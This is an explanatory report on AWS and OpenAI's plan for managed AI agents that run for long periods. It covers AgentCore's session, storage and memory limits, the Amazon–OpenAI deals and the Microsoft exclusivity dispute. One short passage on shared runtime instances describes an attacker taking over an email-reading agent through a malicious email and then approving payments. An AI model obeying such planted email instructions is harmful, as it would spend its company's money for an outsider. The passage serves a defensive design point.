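# AWS and OpenAI's plan for AI agents that run for years with elastic pricing

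## What AWS said in September 2026, and what the words mean

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. It took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT family of AI models. On 23 September 2026, the trade publication CRN ran an interview with Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, about what the two companies were building together. The article, *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’* (Haranas, 2026), quotes Wood on an "ongoing engineering project" to create "a next-generation harness for fully managed agents". An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The harness is the software around the model that keeps those steps going, and "fully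 managed" means that AWS runs the system for the customer.

Wood expected such agents to run for "hours, days, weeks, years". Wood saw more and more small, specialised agents that customers can combine, rather than one large agent that attempts a bit of everything. Wood described each as having a "very, very low marginal cost", with customers paying only when they use it. A company could then have an agent for every task, employee, customer, AWS resource or transaction. Wood saw no limit to how specialised an agent could become.

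CRN's headline is stronger than the quotations beneath it. It combines "years", from a sentence about what Wood expects of agents in general, with "elastic pricing", from a sentence about the joint product, which Wood said should run "for very long periods of time". A reader could easily conclude that AWS and OpenAI had promised an agent that would run for years, but Wood expressed only an expectation and a design aim. Wood gave no price or release date, and pointed to no agent that had already run for years. No agent could have done so on AWS's own agent service, whose first version dates from July 2025.

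Wood also did not define "elastic pricing", which is not a standard term. The remark about paying only for use suggests a bill that rises and falls with use and approaches zero while the agent is idle, though the term could mean prices that move with demand, as air fares do. "Marginal cost", the cost of one more unit, is just as ambiguous, because the unit could be one more agent or one more hour of an existing agent's work. Using an agent for every transaction makes sense only if adding an agent costs almost nothing, and running one for years also requires a low hourly cost.

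Haranas (2026), *AWS AI Chief On Making AI ‘Cheap And Easy’*, a companion interview that CRN published on 1 October, focuses more on the cost of adding agents. Wood wants building another valuable AI system to be as quick and cheap as building another website. Wood recalled that there were perhaps 10 or 12 really big websites thirty years ago, counted "6 or 12" economically valuable uses of AI today, and pictured many millions. The interview also covers AgentCore, the part of AWS's model service Amazon Bedrock that supplies computing, memory, identity and tool access for agents built on any model. Wood said agents on AgentCore can run for "days, weeks, or even months", a more modest claim than in September. This need not mean that AWS has scaled back its plans, since Wood was now describing a product that customers could already use, while the September remarks were about where AWS was heading.

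### The parts of an agent

Suppose a company sets up an agent to watch several hundred supplier contracts all year. On most days little happens. When a supplier emails a new price list or a renewal date approaches, the agent works for a few minutes, then sits idle until the next event.

Those few minutes consist of an agent loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's set of software agents. The harness first assembles a prompt, which here would contain the company's instructions, a list of available tools and the supplier's email. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as one to fetch the contract. The harness makes the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Once the prompt includes the clause that caps price rises at 3 per cent, the model requests last year's invoice and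 then a draft letter of objection. The loop ends when a response contains no tool request, and control returns to the user. Bolin calls everything from the first input to the final message a turn, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

Models take in and produce text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. The count climbs quickly because the harness resends the whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent has gathered 200,000 tokens after 200 steps, but the model has received 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 20 million. Codex uses caching to reuse the computation for the unchanged start of the prompt. Bolin explains that this makes the model's work grow in proportion to the length of the history instead of its square.

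Caching doesn't help with the other constraint, the context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version so that work can continue, a process called compaction. An agent that kept a year of correspondence in one conversation would need compaction many times.

The terms "state" and "session" also matter for agents that run for years. State is what an agent keeps from one step or session to the next, such as files, conversation history, or a note that a supplier has promised an answer by March. A session is one continuous period in which an agent has its own computing environment. In *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (February 2026), OpenAI argued for state, writing that many prototypes handle one prompt and one answer, whereas production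 work runs over many steps and depends on earlier actions and approvals.

By default, AgentCore keeps very little state after a session's machine shuts down. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, each session gets its own microVM, a small, fast-starting virtual machine isolated from all others. If the contract agent finishes its letter at 9.04 and gets no further work for 15 minutes, AWS shuts down the machine and erases its memory and disk. To keep files, a customer has to configure persistent storage. AWS also offers a separate memory service for things like conversation history and learned preferences. AWS uses "session" for the identifier that ties these pieces together as well. The identifier stays valid after the machine shuts down, and the next call that includes it starts a new machine.

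### From rented hours to rented milliseconds

At five minutes a day, the contract agent works for about 30 of the 8,760 hours in a year. It waits more than 99 per cent of the time, and the appeal of Wood's plan depends largely on who pays for that waiting time.

Elasticity, in cloud computing, means that customers can add or release computing power as their needs change and pay accordingly. AWS began selling it in August 2006 with EC2, which rented out virtual servers at 10 cents per clock hour. Jeff Barr wrote in AWS's launch post, *Amazon EC2 Beta*, that companies previously had to buy or rent enough servers in advance to handle growth and sudden bursts of traffic. Hardware sat idle if they overestimated, and visitors saw a "site too busy" message if they underestimated. Barr quoted a prospective user who needed 15 to 20 machines to process brain scans, but only for a couple of hours every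 few weeks. Another proposed starting a server only when somebody needed the company's inventory program. In August 2026, AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* listed paying only for what one uses among the things that had not changed.

Renting by the hour still left a good deal of idle time. *AWS Lambda turns 10* (All Things Distributed, 2024) describes customers with whole fleets of EC2 servers that only waited to run some small function, such as writing to a database. AWS launched Lambda in November 2014 to address this. The customer uploads code and names an event that should trigger it. When the event occurs, AWS finds a machine, runs the code and releases the machine. The internal planning document, which the article reprints, proposed billing in units of 250 milliseconds and promised that there would "never be a charge for idle time". AWS had cut the unit to 100 milliseconds by launch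 (AWS, 2014) and later cut it to one.

The contract agent illustrates how much the billing unit matters. At EC2's 2006 rate, a server left on all year would cost $876. Starting it once a day and paying for a full hour each time would cost $36.50, and paying only for the five minutes the agent works each day would cost about $3. These figures exclude tokens, which the customer pays for separately. They use a twenty-year-old price only to isolate the effect of the billing unit.

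The original version of Lambda would have been poorly suited to running an agent. AWS told developers that in the 2014 preview, a function could run for at most 60 seconds and could not store anything permanently on the machine. AWS has since loosened both constraints. In December 2025, it introduced durable functions, which save their progress at checkpoints and can suspend themselves for up to a year (AWS, 2025). AWS said customers pay nothing for idle computing during the wait. Standard workflows in an older AWS service for multi-step business processes can also last up to one year.

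AWS's descriptions of these services help explain Wood's wording. AWS writes that a durable execution "can run for up to 1 year", although no single stretch of computing inside it can last longer than 90 minutes. AWS therefore already uses "run" to include long periods of inactivity. The comparison with agents is limited, because a programmer writes the steps of a durable function beforehand, while an agent works out its steps as it goes and needs its history to do so.

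### Three meanings of "runs for years"

AgentCore does not offer a process that runs continuously for years. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, a microVM can run for at most 8 hours, and a runtime instance, a rented server on which AgentCore can also run agent sessions, for at most 14 days. The clock starts when the machine does, and the customer cannot reset it. A customer could instead leave an ordinary EC2 server on and pay for the 99 per cent of the time it is idle, but the agent loop, as Bolin describes it, would still stop at the end of every turn.

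Engineers have another reason to avoid tying an agent to one machine. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, at first put the harness, working files and record of events for its hosted agents in a single container, a sealed software environment. When a container failed, the whole session was lost. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic then moved the record out of the container to a separate log that only grows. If a harness crashes now, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

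Anthropic's design uses chained sessions, in which one long job passes through many short-lived environments that share saved state, so the job can outlast any machine it runs on. The weak point is the handover between sessions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as writing, "Each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats Anthropic's comparison with a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive knowing nothing of the previous shift.

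A summary helps, but writing one means guessing what will matter later. Suppose a detail from a January negotiation has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each day's handover and can't be restored once lost. Its chance of lasting the year is then about 69 per cent. With a complete log, the agent can recover the detail, provided something prompts it to look.

"Runs for years" can also describe a standing assignment that an agent acts on only when an event triggers it. The instruction, permissions and trigger stay in place until the company switches the assignment off. Each supplier email starts a new run, in which the agent reads the contract, acts and stops. The next run may need nothing from the previous one except an up-to-date contract file. A nightly backup job runs for years in the same sense.

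These meanings call for different evidence. For a continuous process, the evidence is how long the machine stayed up. For chained sessions, it is whether the agent still understands its job accurately after hundreds of handovers, which is much harder to establish. For a standing assignment, it is whether the trigger fires and the short runs mostly produce correct results. Even if the assignment lasts a year, the model's work on any given day is little harder than on the first day.

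Wood's words almost rule out a continuous process, because a customer who pays only for use has no reason to keep a program running overnight. They leave open whether he meant chained sessions or a standing assignment. An agent for one transaction ends when the transaction does, while an agent for one employee might last as long as the employment and would be of little use if it forgot the employee every evening. Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, the product that came out of the joint project, suggests chained sessions. AWS advertises agents that preserve context and continue through "long-running assignments" on the product's page, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI*, which was still labelled "preview" in November 2026.

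### Agents that "come up, go down"

The September article also contains a rather different forecast from Jay Modh, founder and chief executive of Inituitive.AI (CRN's spelling), a channel partner that helps bring AWS's services to other businesses. Modh told Haranas that any large enterprise would have millions of agents running at a given moment, and that "nonpersistent agents will come up, go down". Modh expects business users, not technology teams, to drive adoption. Because Modh sells into this market and was plainly enthusiastic about the partnership, the number is best taken as a rough indication of scale.

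The two forecasts contradict each other only if Wood meant a continuous process. Under either of the other meanings, both can be true, with Modh describing the machines and Wood the job. AWS's documentation already describes such a combination, in which the microVM disappears after 15 idle minutes but the identifier persists. Wood's small agents, one per transaction, would also start and stop in roughly the numbers Modh has in mind. A December remark by AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, fits this reading. He said in Furrier (2026), *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, that agents want their computing infrastructure "in milliseconds". A start-up time that short is worth paying for mainly if agents request new machines throughout the day.

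Modh and Wood may still disagree, depending on what Modh meant by "nonpersistent", which the article does not explain. If only the machine is temporary, they are describing the same system. If the state is lost too, the contract agent that accepted a supplier's apology and a discount in January will have no record of either in July, and may well object to a price it has already agreed to.

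## July 2025 to August 2026: from eight-hour agent sessions to fourteen-day ones

The service that hosts the contract agent largely determines whether the agent still has a record in July of a discount it accepted in January. AWS released a preview of its hosting service, AgentCore, on 16 July 2025 (AWS News Feed, *Make agents a reality with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2025) and made it generally available on 13 October (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2025). At that point, a session could last up to eight hours. Over the next ten months, AWS added storage that persists after a session's machine shuts down, and then machines that can run for up to 14 days.

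### The parts of AgentCore

AgentCore is a group of services that customers can use separately or together. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (Preview) FAQs* describes seven, and four of them matter most for long-lived agents. Runtime supplies the computing environment. Memory stores information for later sessions. Gateway turns a company's existing software into tools an agent can call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Identity stores the credentials an agent needs to use other services. The other three are a web browser, a sealed environment for running code the agent writes, and monitoring.

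To answer a supplier's email, the contract agent would run on Runtime, search Memory for past dealings with the supplier, and fetch the contract through Gateway using a credential from Identity. The model normally runs elsewhere, on Bedrock or with another provider, so the session's machine needs only enough power for the harness and any local tools. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists a standard maximum of two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, about as much as a modest laptop.

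At first, customers also had to supply their own harness, often from an open-source framework. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a ready-made harness entered preview in April 2026 and became generally available in June. It runs on Runtime, so an agent that uses it has the same time limits as any other agent there.

### The life of a microVM session

A session begins when the customer's application calls the agent with a new session identifier. AgentCore starts a microVM and sends later calls with the same identifier to that machine. The application must track which identifier belongs to which user, because AWS does not enforce the match.

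The session is active while the agent handles a request, runs a command or works on a background task. A caller can wait at most 15 minutes for an ordinary reply. For longer jobs, the agent can reply that it has started and then keep working in the background for up to eight hours. When the agent has nothing left to do, the session becomes idle and a second timer starts. This timer is set to 15 minutes by default, but customers can choose anything from one minute to eight hours, and every new call resets it.

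An agent that spends an hour on a report without contacting anyone can look idle from outside. AgentCore therefore checks the agent's software regularly, and the software returns either "Healthy", meaning idle, or "HealthyBusy", along with the time its status last changed. AWS's *Handle asynchronous and long running agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* warns that if the response omits the time, the idle timer will end the session even though the agent is busy. A developer can also cause this by letting the agent's main task block the health check, and either mistake can end an eight-hour job after 15 minutes.

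A session's machine shuts down when the idle timer runs out, the machine reaches its maximum lifetime, the customer stops it, or AgentCore detects that it is unhealthy. It then has up to 15 seconds to finish writing logs and complete other processes. The shutdown erases the conversation, the user's preferences and any unfinished calculations unless the customer has set up storage elsewhere. The next call to the session starts a new microVM with a new eight-hour limit.

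AWS has not raised the eight-hour limit on each microVM's lifetime, but it has raised other limits. In June 2026, it increased the default number of active sessions per account from 1,000 to 5,000 in its two largest regions for the service, and from 500 to 2,500 elsewhere. In November it introduced an option that lets a session use up to eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory at busy moments. Allowing more sessions without longer lifetimes suits Wood's picture of many small agents better than it suits one agent running without a break. Modh forecasts millions of agents running at once in a single company, which is at least 200 times the highest default, though customers can ask AWS to raise their limit.

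### March 2026: files that outlast the machine

In 2025, the preview FAQs advertised "checkpointing and recovery capabilities" for interrupted agents, but these seem not to have covered an agent's files. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026), before AWS added managed session storage, the code and other files that agents produced disappeared when a session stopped, unless developers wrote code to save and restore them.

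Session storage, which entered preview on 25 March 2026, does this automatically for one directory that the customer chooses. The directory is empty on the first call. As the agent writes files there, AgentCore copies them in the background to storage that survives the loss of the machine, and it copies any remaining changes when the session stops. A later call with the same identifier starts a new microVM, and AgentCore restores the directory before the agent resumes.

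Only files survive when the machine shuts down. Running programs do not restart by themselves, and the conversation is lost unless the agent's software saved it as a file. AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime* includes a sample coding agent that saves its conversation history alongside its project files. In the example, the agent writes a small calculator program, its session stops, and the user then asks for a multiplication function. The new session has both the program and the earlier conversation, so the agent can see that it wrote the program and tell which file the user means.

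The copying happens in the background, so durable storage can lag slightly behind the machine. AWS saves the last changes during a "graceful shutdown", so if the machine fails abruptly, the agent would presumably lose its most recent changes.

At launch, each session could store up to 1 GB, and AWS kept the files for 14 days after the last call. Neither limit has changed, customers cannot raise the 1 GB cap, and AWS still labels the feature a preview. One gigabyte is enough for several hundred contracts of a megabyte each.

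The 14-day limit is more awkward. Suppose the company gives each supplier its own small agent and session, in line with Wood's preference for specialised agents. The agent for a supplier that writes once a month will start with an empty directory every time. The company could call each session weekly to keep its files, but this would add work and some cost.

Updating the agent also erases session storage. If the company fixes a bug and releases a new version, the next call to each existing session starts with a fresh file system. An agent that runs for years will need many updates, so session storage cannot hold the only copy of anything important.

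In May 2026, AWS announced a more durable alternative in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports bring-your-own file system* (2026). Customers can connect sessions to file storage in their own AWS accounts. These files don't expire, they survive updates to the agent, and several agents can use them at once. Customers have to set up a private network and keep agents from overwriting each other's work. The extra effort is probably worthwhile for a standing assignment like the contract agent's, since the company already needs a permanent copy of its contracts.

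### August 2026: runtime instances

Kamino (2026), in *AgentCore Runtime Instances have been released!*, dates the general availability of runtime instances to 7 August 2026. These EC2 servers run in the customer's own account, and AWS starts, patches and removes them. The customer first writes a template, which AWS calls a capacity provider, listing the permitted server types, network settings and disks. AgentCore then starts one server for each session. AWS's *Instances* compares the new option with microVMs:

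| | MicroVM | Runtime instance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum lifetime | 8 hours | 14 days |
| Agents in one session | 1 | Up to 20 |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) | No | Yes, on supported server types |
| Operating system | Linux on Arm processors | Linux on Arm or x86 processors |
| When AWS recommends it | Lightweight jobs that start fast and finish within hours | Jobs that last for days, need GPUs or involve several agents working together |

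AgentCore also shuts down a runtime instance's server after eight hours, unless the customer chooses a longer lifetime. It keeps any separate disks that the customer defined in the template, and calling the session again starts a new server and reattaches them. Unlike session storage, which has a 14-day idle limit, these disks remain until the customer deletes the session or its template, and the customer pays for them until then. The new server may also start from a more recent system image with the latest security patches.

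Kamino tested this with two agents, one that wrote a haiku and another that reviewed it. The first call took 68 seconds, mostly because AWS had to start a server. The second agent joined the same server, read the poem from the shared disk and returned its review in 8.5 seconds. Kamino then stopped the session and called it again. A different server started, and the reviewer could still read the poem after a total of 107.5 seconds. This was one small test, but it confirmed that the files outlasted the server. A restart of nearly two minutes hardly matters to an agent that works for days, but it is much longer than Garman's "milliseconds" and would not suit an agent that handles one transaction and shuts down.

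Sharing a server also creates a security problem, because code belonging to one agent can read the AWS credentials of every other agent in the session. AWS therefore advises customers not to combine agents that need different permissions. If one agent reads suppliers' emails and another can approve payments, an attacker who takes over the first through a malicious email might also be able to approve payments. The company should put the two agents in separate sessions, even though they would then lose the shared local disk.

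When the announcement came out, Kamino first wondered when anyone would use runtime instances, because agents on microVMs could already keep and share files. Runtime instances are most useful when a program has to keep running for more than eight hours. A three-day simulation can run to the end on a runtime instance, but on microVMs a developer would have to split it into at least nine parts and save its progress between them. An agent that mostly waits gains much less, since it can save its files and release the machine.

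AWS expects many customers to use both microVMs and runtime instances. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* describes a setup AWS encourages, in which a coordinating agent on a microVM passes long jobs to agents on runtime instances. The contract agent could handle its daily emails on microVMs and use a runtime instance only for a job such as a week-long review of every contract the company has signed.

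### What AgentCore Memory keeps

Files are a clumsy way to track a year of correspondence because the agent has to know which file to open. AWS tells developers to keep lasting context in AgentCore Memory rather than in the session.

The first is short-term memory, a record of events. The application saves messages as they arrive, and since August 2026 it has also been able to save structured data such as activity logs. Each event stays close to the original, so a supplier's email would remain in the supplier's own words. The customer chooses how long to keep events, from 7 to 365 days.

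The second is long-term memory. A language model extracts shorter records from the events, using one or more strategies the customer selects. The strategies can pick out facts, identify preferences, write summaries, or record episodes, which are particular experiences the agent has had. In a later session, the agent searches these records and adds the relevant ones to its prompt. Since April 2026, customers have also been able to attach labels, such as a department or priority, so that a search returns only matching records. In October 2026, AWS let customers set an expiry date for long-term records too.

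Extraction saves space but can lose important details. Suppose a supplier writes in January offering a 5 per cent discount if the company orders 1,000 units by June. The model might extract only the discount. The company orders just 600 units, but in July the agent finds this record and wrongly disputes a full-price invoice. The original event would show the mistake, but nothing in the extracted record indicates that a condition is missing.

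The 365-day maximum makes this more serious for an agent assigned to work for several years. After three years, AgentCore Memory would contain extracted records from the whole period but original events from only the last year. The company can avoid this by archiving the emails in its own storage and giving the agent a tool to search them.

### Running for a year

An agent that ran continuously for a 365-day year would need 1,095 eight-hour sessions on microVMs, with 1,094 handovers between them. On runtime instances, it would need 27 sessions of up to fourteen days, with 26 handovers, and the last session would cover a single day.

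The difference matters if each handover carries some risk. If a detail has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each handover, as in the earlier illustration, its chance of lasting the year is about 33 per cent with 1,094 handovers and 97 per cent with 26. A file on a permanent disk should be far more likely to survive. Waiting for new servers is a minor issue by comparison, since 26 restarts as long as Kamino's would take about 47 minutes a year.

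An agent that works intermittently can go through more machines than one that never stops. The contract agent, which works once a day, would use about 365 microVMs a year. If it received a one-minute task every 20 minutes, the default idle timer would shut the machine down before each new task, and the agent would use 26,280 a year. Raising the idle timer to half an hour would reduce that to 1,095, but the company would then keep a machine running all year that was idle most of the time.

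At every handover, files survive only if the agent wrote them to storage that outlasts the machine. Memories survive only if the application saved the events, and they help only if the agent searches for them. Anything held only in the machine's working memory, such as a plan the agent has not written down, disappears.

The agent may also change between sessions. A running microVM keeps the version of the code it started with, and the next one uses any updated version. Customers who accept the default settings of AWS's harness can also get a different model, because AWS sometimes changes its recommended model. A new model might interpret an old note differently from the model that wrote it. Customers who want consistent behaviour can keep the same model and instructions, though over several years they will probably want the improvements.

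Expiring credentials can also interrupt a long-running agent. AgentCore periodically refreshes the credentials that agents on runtime instances use for AWS. But to reach an outside service on a user's behalf, such as a supplier's ordering system, an agent often needs a token, a digital pass that the service issues once the user has given permission. During the preview, AWS said that Identity stores these tokens and prompts the user for permission again when one expires. That works well when an employee has just given the agent a task, but if a token expires overnight, the agent may have to wait until someone is available to respond. If the employee who gave permission has left the company months later, someone else will need to approve the agent's access, and the company may not notice until the agent fails.

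Unfinished tool calls are perhaps the easiest thing to lose. By default, a call through Gateway can last up to 15 minutes. Since October 2026, a tool that needs longer has been able to return a task number immediately and keep working. If the agent saves the number, its next session can use it to check progress and collect the result. But if the machine shuts down first, the job may finish without the agent getting the result.

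The consequences are worse when the tool takes an action the agent should not repeat. Suppose the contract agent sends an order for 1,000 units and its machine fails before the confirmation arrives. In its next session, the agent finds a note that it planned to place the order but no record that it did. If it sends the order again, the company may receive 2,000 units, but if it assumes the first order went through, the company may receive none. Software engineers usually attach a unique reference number to each order so that the receiving system can recognise and ignore a duplicate. AgentCore can preserve the note with the reference number, but the protection works only if the supplier's system checks the number.

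## November 2025 to April 2026: the investment, the chips and the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights

AgentCore can host an agent built on any model, but AWS could not sell OpenAI's best models during AgentCore's first nine months. The only OpenAI models on Bedrock were open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft was the only cloud company that could offer OpenAI's other models, through its Azure service. OpenAI changed this through two agreements with Amazon and two with Microsoft, all within six months.

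### The $38 billion computing agreement

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion, and added $10 billion at the start of 2023, according to *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (Tanna, 2026). Microsoft also had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. According to GeekWire, OpenAI also could not develop products jointly with other companies.

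The two companies loosened these terms on 28 October 2025. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and let OpenAI build some products with third parties, as it explained in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025). In the same agreement, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

Six days later, OpenAI and AWS announced a computing agreement worth $38 billion over seven years. According to *AWS and OpenAI announce multi-year strategic partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), the agreement gave OpenAI access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the heavy computing for AI. AWS aimed to have all this capacity running before the end of 2026. OpenAI could also expand to tens of millions of ordinary processors "to rapidly scale agentic workloads". Agents need both kinds of chip because GPUs produce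 the model's text, while ordinary processors can run the tools it uses, such as one that fetches an invoice.

This was still a rental contract. OpenAI could train its models and run ChatGPT on AWS's machines, but the announcement gave AWS no new right to sell OpenAI's leading models to its own customers.

### The deal of 27 February 2026

The next agreement made Amazon an investor in OpenAI and a partner in building products. Amazon would invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion and adding $35 billion "when certain conditions are met", according to its announcement. OpenAI expanded its AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years and committed to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The industry uses gigawatts, a measure of electrical power, as a rough guide to computing capacity. GeekWire compares one gigawatt to the output of a large nuclear plant.

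AWS became the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage teams of agents. Microsoft and OpenAI stated the same day that Frontier would continue to run on Azure, so a company could buy it through AWS while its agents ran in Microsoft's data centres. OpenAI also agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's customer-facing applications. Amazon and OpenAI promised to build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for agents and sell it through Bedrock.

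Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, sets out the conditions on the $35 billion. Amazon could buy the shares whenever it chose, but had to buy them if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. The public copy of the contract blacks out the milestone, but GeekWire found that Amazon would have five business days to buy all the remaining shares once OpenAI met it. The commitment would end at the close of 2028, or earlier if the companies terminated their collaboration agreement, which they have not published.

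Two days before the deal, The Information reported that the milestone under negotiation concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks. Reuters relayed the report in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the deal had no AGI clause. But the remark doesn't settle the question, because Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, whereas this milestone would trigger a payment.

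Amazon has since paid the full $50 billion. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes the quarterly report in which Amazon recorded the first $15 billion. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* cites a filing of 31 July and reports that Amazon paid another $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say why it had paid. Amazon probably chose to buy at least the first part of the remaining $35 billion, since the milestone would have obliged it to buy the full amount within days. A milestone reached at the very end of June would also fit the dates.

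Amazon was the largest investor in a funding round that closed at $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). At that valuation, $50 billion is about 6 per cent of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent in October 2025.

### What the runtime promised

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send requests to another. With a stateless API, VentureBeat explains, the model has no memory of earlier requests unless the developer resends the whole history. Anyone building an agent this way has to work out where to store state, how to call tools, how to handle errors and how to resume an interrupted job.

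OpenAI promised that the Stateful Runtime Environment would take over this work inside the customer's AWS environment. It would carry forward the agent's history, the state of its tools and workflows, and the limits on its identity and permissions. If the contract agent asked a manager on Friday to approve an order, it could resume the request on Monday with the same spending limit.

AWS already sold several of these parts through AgentCore, which had offered memory and identity services since 2025. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, still told CNBC that "there's nothing else like that today", in remarks Amazon published. He emphasised that the two companies were training the system together on AWS's infrastructure. A model trained with a particular memory service and set of tools may well use them more reliably. The announcement included no test results and said only that the runtime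 would launch "in the next few months".

### Why state mattered legally

Under Microsoft's October contract with OpenAI, API products that OpenAI developed with another company had to run on Azure, while non-API products could run on any cloud. A service that developers would use through Bedrock could plausibly count as either.

On the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote in *Microsoft and OpenAI joint statement on continuing partnership* (Microsoft, 2026) that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs, a word absent from Microsoft's October post. They maintained that the terms had not changed and added that any stateless calls to OpenAI's models arising from the work with Amazon would run on Azure.

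That condition was awkward for Amazon. The harness resends the history at every step, so even an agent with a long memory can use a stateless model. If the contract agent took 200 steps to review a supplier's terms, those steps might, on a strict reading, count as 200 stateless calls, all of which had to go to Azure. AWS would then keep the files and memories while Microsoft ran the model. Yet Amazon had said that OpenAI's Trainium capacity would support the new runtime, which implies that at least some of the models would run on AWS.

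In March, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI. Reuters could not verify the report. According to Tanna's summary of the report, Microsoft executives thought the planned approach was unworkable and would violate the spirit of their agreement, "if not the letter". The companies were trying to resolve the dispute without going to court.

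According to TechSpot, OpenAI argued that Microsoft's exclusivity covered only stateless access, and that OpenAI could build products with others as long as it did not offer those products primarily as APIs. Microsoft countered that nobody could practically build such a system without stateless calls underneath. Microsoft had a reasonable point about the engineering, given how the agent loop works. But customers would be buying an agent service, and whether the contract covered model calls hidden inside one depended on terms the companies had not published in full.

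### The revision of April 2026

The companies avoided a court case by changing the contract. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026), in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, announced that OpenAI could serve all its products on any cloud. The main terms changed as follows:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's models through an API | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
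| Products built with another company | Azure only for API products, any cloud for others | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until an expert panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from reselling OpenAI's products | None |

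Microsoft kept some advantages. OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the end of Microsoft's own revenue-share payments as compensation for losing exclusivity. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on when a panel verifies AGI. According to the February statement, these payments have always included a share of revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. Microsoft therefore presumably earns something when an AWS customer pays for an OpenAI agent, at least until OpenAI's payments reach the cap on them.

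Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, and calls the revision Microsoft's "official permission". The timing supports this reading. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*, AWS launched limited previews of OpenAI's models, Codex and the jointly built agent service the day after the revision. The companies must have done most of the work while Microsoft's exclusivity was still in force.

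### Trainium and the cost of a token

Under Wood's plan, a customer would pay little while an agent waits. The remaining cost is inference, or running a trained model, which the agent does whenever it reads an email or chooses a tool. Amazon designed its Trainium chip as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's GPUs, and it can run models as well as train them.

The hardware cost of a token is roughly the hourly cost of a chip, including electricity, divided by the number of tokens it processes in an hour. If a chip costs $4 an hour and processes 2 million tokens in that time, the cost is $2 per million tokens. If Amazon can make its own chips for less than it pays Nvidia, the hourly cost falls. Faster chips spread that cost over more tokens.

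Amazon expects to begin delivering the next version, Trainium4, in 2027. It expects the chip to have more memory, faster memory access and much faster arithmetic in FP4, a format that stores each number in 4 bits. A model stored in 16-bit numbers shrinks to about a quarter of its size when converted to FP4. Memory matters because a chip has to read large parts of the model to produce each new token, and because an agent's long history also takes up memory while the model works on it.

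The companies argue that cheaper chips could make agents cheaper, but they have published little measured evidence for this. In its announcement, Amazon says the agreement "lowers the cost" of producing intelligence at scale, without giving a cost per token or a comparison with Nvidia's chips.

Sales figures are weak evidence because they measure demand. In its first-quarter results, Amazon put the annual revenue rate of its chips business, which includes ordinary processors and other chips as well as Trainium, at more than $20 billion. Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026) reports a rate of more than $25 billion by July. Customers may have chosen Trainium for its price, but they may also have wanted capacity that they couldn't get elsewhere. Amazon is also an investor in two of the most prominent customers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

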